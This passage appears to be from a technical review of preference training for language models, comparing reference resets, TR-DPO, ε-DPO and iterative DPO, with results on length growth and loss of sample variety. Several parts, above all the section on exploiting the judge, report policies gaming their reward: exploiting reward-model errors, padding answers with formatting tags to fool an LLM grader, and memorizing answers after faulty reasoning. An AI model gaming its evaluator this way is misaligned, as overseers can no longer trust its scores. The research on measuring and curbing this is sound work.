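Ackermann and colleagues also derive the β/n rule, which predicts that a weaker penalty should work as well as resets. On Pythia 1B, none of the fixed values of β they tried worked as well. In one comparison, they ran resets at β = 0.3 and a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which should produce about the same policy after five rounds. The smaller reward model scored the two policies similarly, but the larger one scored the policy trained with resets much higher. Lowering β to β/i in round i, while keeping the original reference, closed only part of the gap.

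Their explanation is that a large gradient can mean the policy is exploiting an error in the learned reward. True quality should change little between two answers that mean nearly the same thing, so if the learned reward changes sharply between them, at least one of its scores is probably wrong. A policy that exploits such a narrow peak loses a lot of reward when its parameters change slightly, which makes the gradient large.

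They make this precise for pairs of answers within a distance δ of each other. Suppose the true reward can differ by at most Lδ within such a pair, but the learned reward differs by more than K, where K is greater than Lδ. If the policy produces pairs like this with probability P, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P.

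The excess is at least 0.013 when K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%. The part of the argument that links gradients to such pairs assumes a policy with continuous, normally distributed actions, which a language model doesn't have.

The measurements follow the predicted pattern. After each reset, the gradient jumped and the reward climbed. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current summaries. The next round started from a region where the reward was more reliable. Longer rounds worked better, which is consistent with this pattern because the gradient shrinks mainly after the reward has stopped rising.

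To test the idea directly, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. On general instructions, Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons with this penalty, against 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets. These results support the gradient account, but they also show that resets don't always beat a fixed reference. The gradient penalty can't detect errors that are broad and flat, which may include a reward model's general bias toward long answers.

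It is doubtful that the account applies to offline training. Moving the reference changed DPO's win rates by less than 2 points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO has no sharp reward peaks for resets to avoid because it doesn't use a separate reward model.

### Quality at equal KL

TR-DPO has a different motivation, which is to reduce over-optimization. The TR-DPO paper attributes this problem to the DPO loss, which flattens as margins grow and so constrains the policy less. One version of the method copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals, and the other repeatedly blends some of the policy's weights into the reference.

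Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) compared both versions of TR-DPO with DPO and their own method, ε-DPO, in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogues at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, then plotted win rate against KL. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the starting model than DPO did. At equal KL, both had lower win rates than ε-DPO, whose best win rate was also higher than DPO's.

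ε-DPO keeps the reference model fixed and adjusts β separately for each pair. It estimates what the policy would look like at a slightly smaller or larger β by combining the policy's token scores f with those of the reference model:

- for β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε) · f_policy − ε · f_ref
- for β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε) · f_policy + ε · f_ref.

A pair gets the smaller β if the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows steadily as β falls, and the larger one if the lead grows as β rises. Apart from the renormalization at each token, the lead grows with a smaller β exactly when the pair's DPO margin is positive. The method therefore lowers β on pairs the policy has already learned and raises both β and the gradient on pairs it hasn't learned yet. The batch's average β becomes the baseline for the next step.

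For Llama 3 8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues set their result beside the scores that TR-DPO's developers had published:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| TR-DPO, copied reference | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, blended reference | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
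| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

TR-DPO improved on DPO by about 9 points in raw win rate but only about 3 after correcting for length, so longer answers probably account for much of its gain. The comparison at equal KL comes from a paper proposing a competing method and used only one small model. It still suggests that a moving reference improves quality somewhat but increases drift, and that a fixed reference with a better-chosen β can do at least as well.

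### Growth in length

Answers also get longer when training runs in full rounds with new responses. The table shows Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 after three kinds of DPO training. Shen and colleagues ran the first two. The third is a public model that Snorkel AI trained over several rounds with much the same method. PairRM, a small model that compares answers, chose the pairs for all three.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
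|---|---|---|---|
| One round, UltraFeedback's responses | 20.8% | 16.4% | 1,623 |
| One round, the model's own responses | 23.7% | 25.2% | 2,198 |
| Several rounds, the model's own responses | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |

From the first row to the last, the raw win rate rises by 14 points and the length-controlled rate by less than 6, while answers become 69% longer. The two teams' settings may differ, so the change in the last step can't be attributed to the extra rounds alone. Shen and colleagues also varied the number of rounds while holding the total number of pairs constant. More rounds with fewer pairs in each gave better peak quality and more stable training, but answers lengthened more than in their single-round runs.

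SimPO's per-token average controls length well in a single run, but it did not when Shen and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in rounds. SimPO's answers grew much longer than those of the other methods they tested.

They suspect that the model's own responses are too alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the two responses in a pair averaged 0.86 when the model wrote both and 0.64 in UltraFeedback. The log-probabilities of the model's two responses differed by only 2.6 nats on average, compared with about 100 in UltraFeedback. PairRM then has little real difference to judge, but the loss still pushes the two responses' probabilities apart. If PairRM slightly favours longer responses, that bias is most likely to decide the outcome when the two are nearly tied. Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs also cause the most likelihood displacement.

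As a remedy, Shen and colleagues multiply the reference term Δ_ref in the DPO loss by 1 + α, where α > 0. This gives a pair more initial weight if the reference model agrees with the judge and less if it disagrees. The change kept answers much shorter while quality remained competitive.

### Shrinking variety and stalling gains

Repeated rounds can also run short of useful comparisons. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, the share of correct solutions rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last. If the policy solves a problem 99% of the time, there is a 74% chance that 30 samples contain no incorrect solution, which leaves no pair to train on for that problem.

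More varied samples also helped. Xiong and colleagues normally took 10 of the 30 solutions from the previous round's model. With this mixture, accuracy on MATH rose by 3.0, 0.6 and 1.5 points in the three rounds, ending at 51.2%. When all 30 solutions came from the current model, accuracy stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5%.

Despite this loss of variety, the model could still solve about as many problems. Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. By this measure, the trained models beat the starting model only when the number of attempts was small, and did about equally well beyond 16 attempts. Preference training had mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

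### Exploiting the judge

The clearest example of a policy learning to exploit its judge comes, again, from online reinforcement learning, where the policy's responses change at every step. Ackermann and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct grade solutions to GSM8K problems and gave it the correct answers. A policy of the same size, trained without restraint, fell from 37.5% accuracy to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with a gradient penalty 67.8%. When an exact check of the answer replaced the judge, training without restraint reached 72.9%, so the collapse came from the judge. A smaller policy learned to raise its score by adding superfluous brackets and formatting tags.

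Offline training on a model's own responses can also make the model worse if the preference signal is weak. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from Qwen3-VL 30B, a model that takes images and text, and built DPO pairs from them in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*. The model averaged 81.1% on three benchmarks before training. Training on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered the average to 75.8%, while training on pairs selected with a checklist written for each question raised it to 82.7%.

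Xiong and colleagues also judged solutions by their final answers, and their models improved. But they noticed that the policy sometimes memorized an answer and gave it after faulty reasoning, so before each round they removed solutions that reached the right answer even though the last piece of code had failed.
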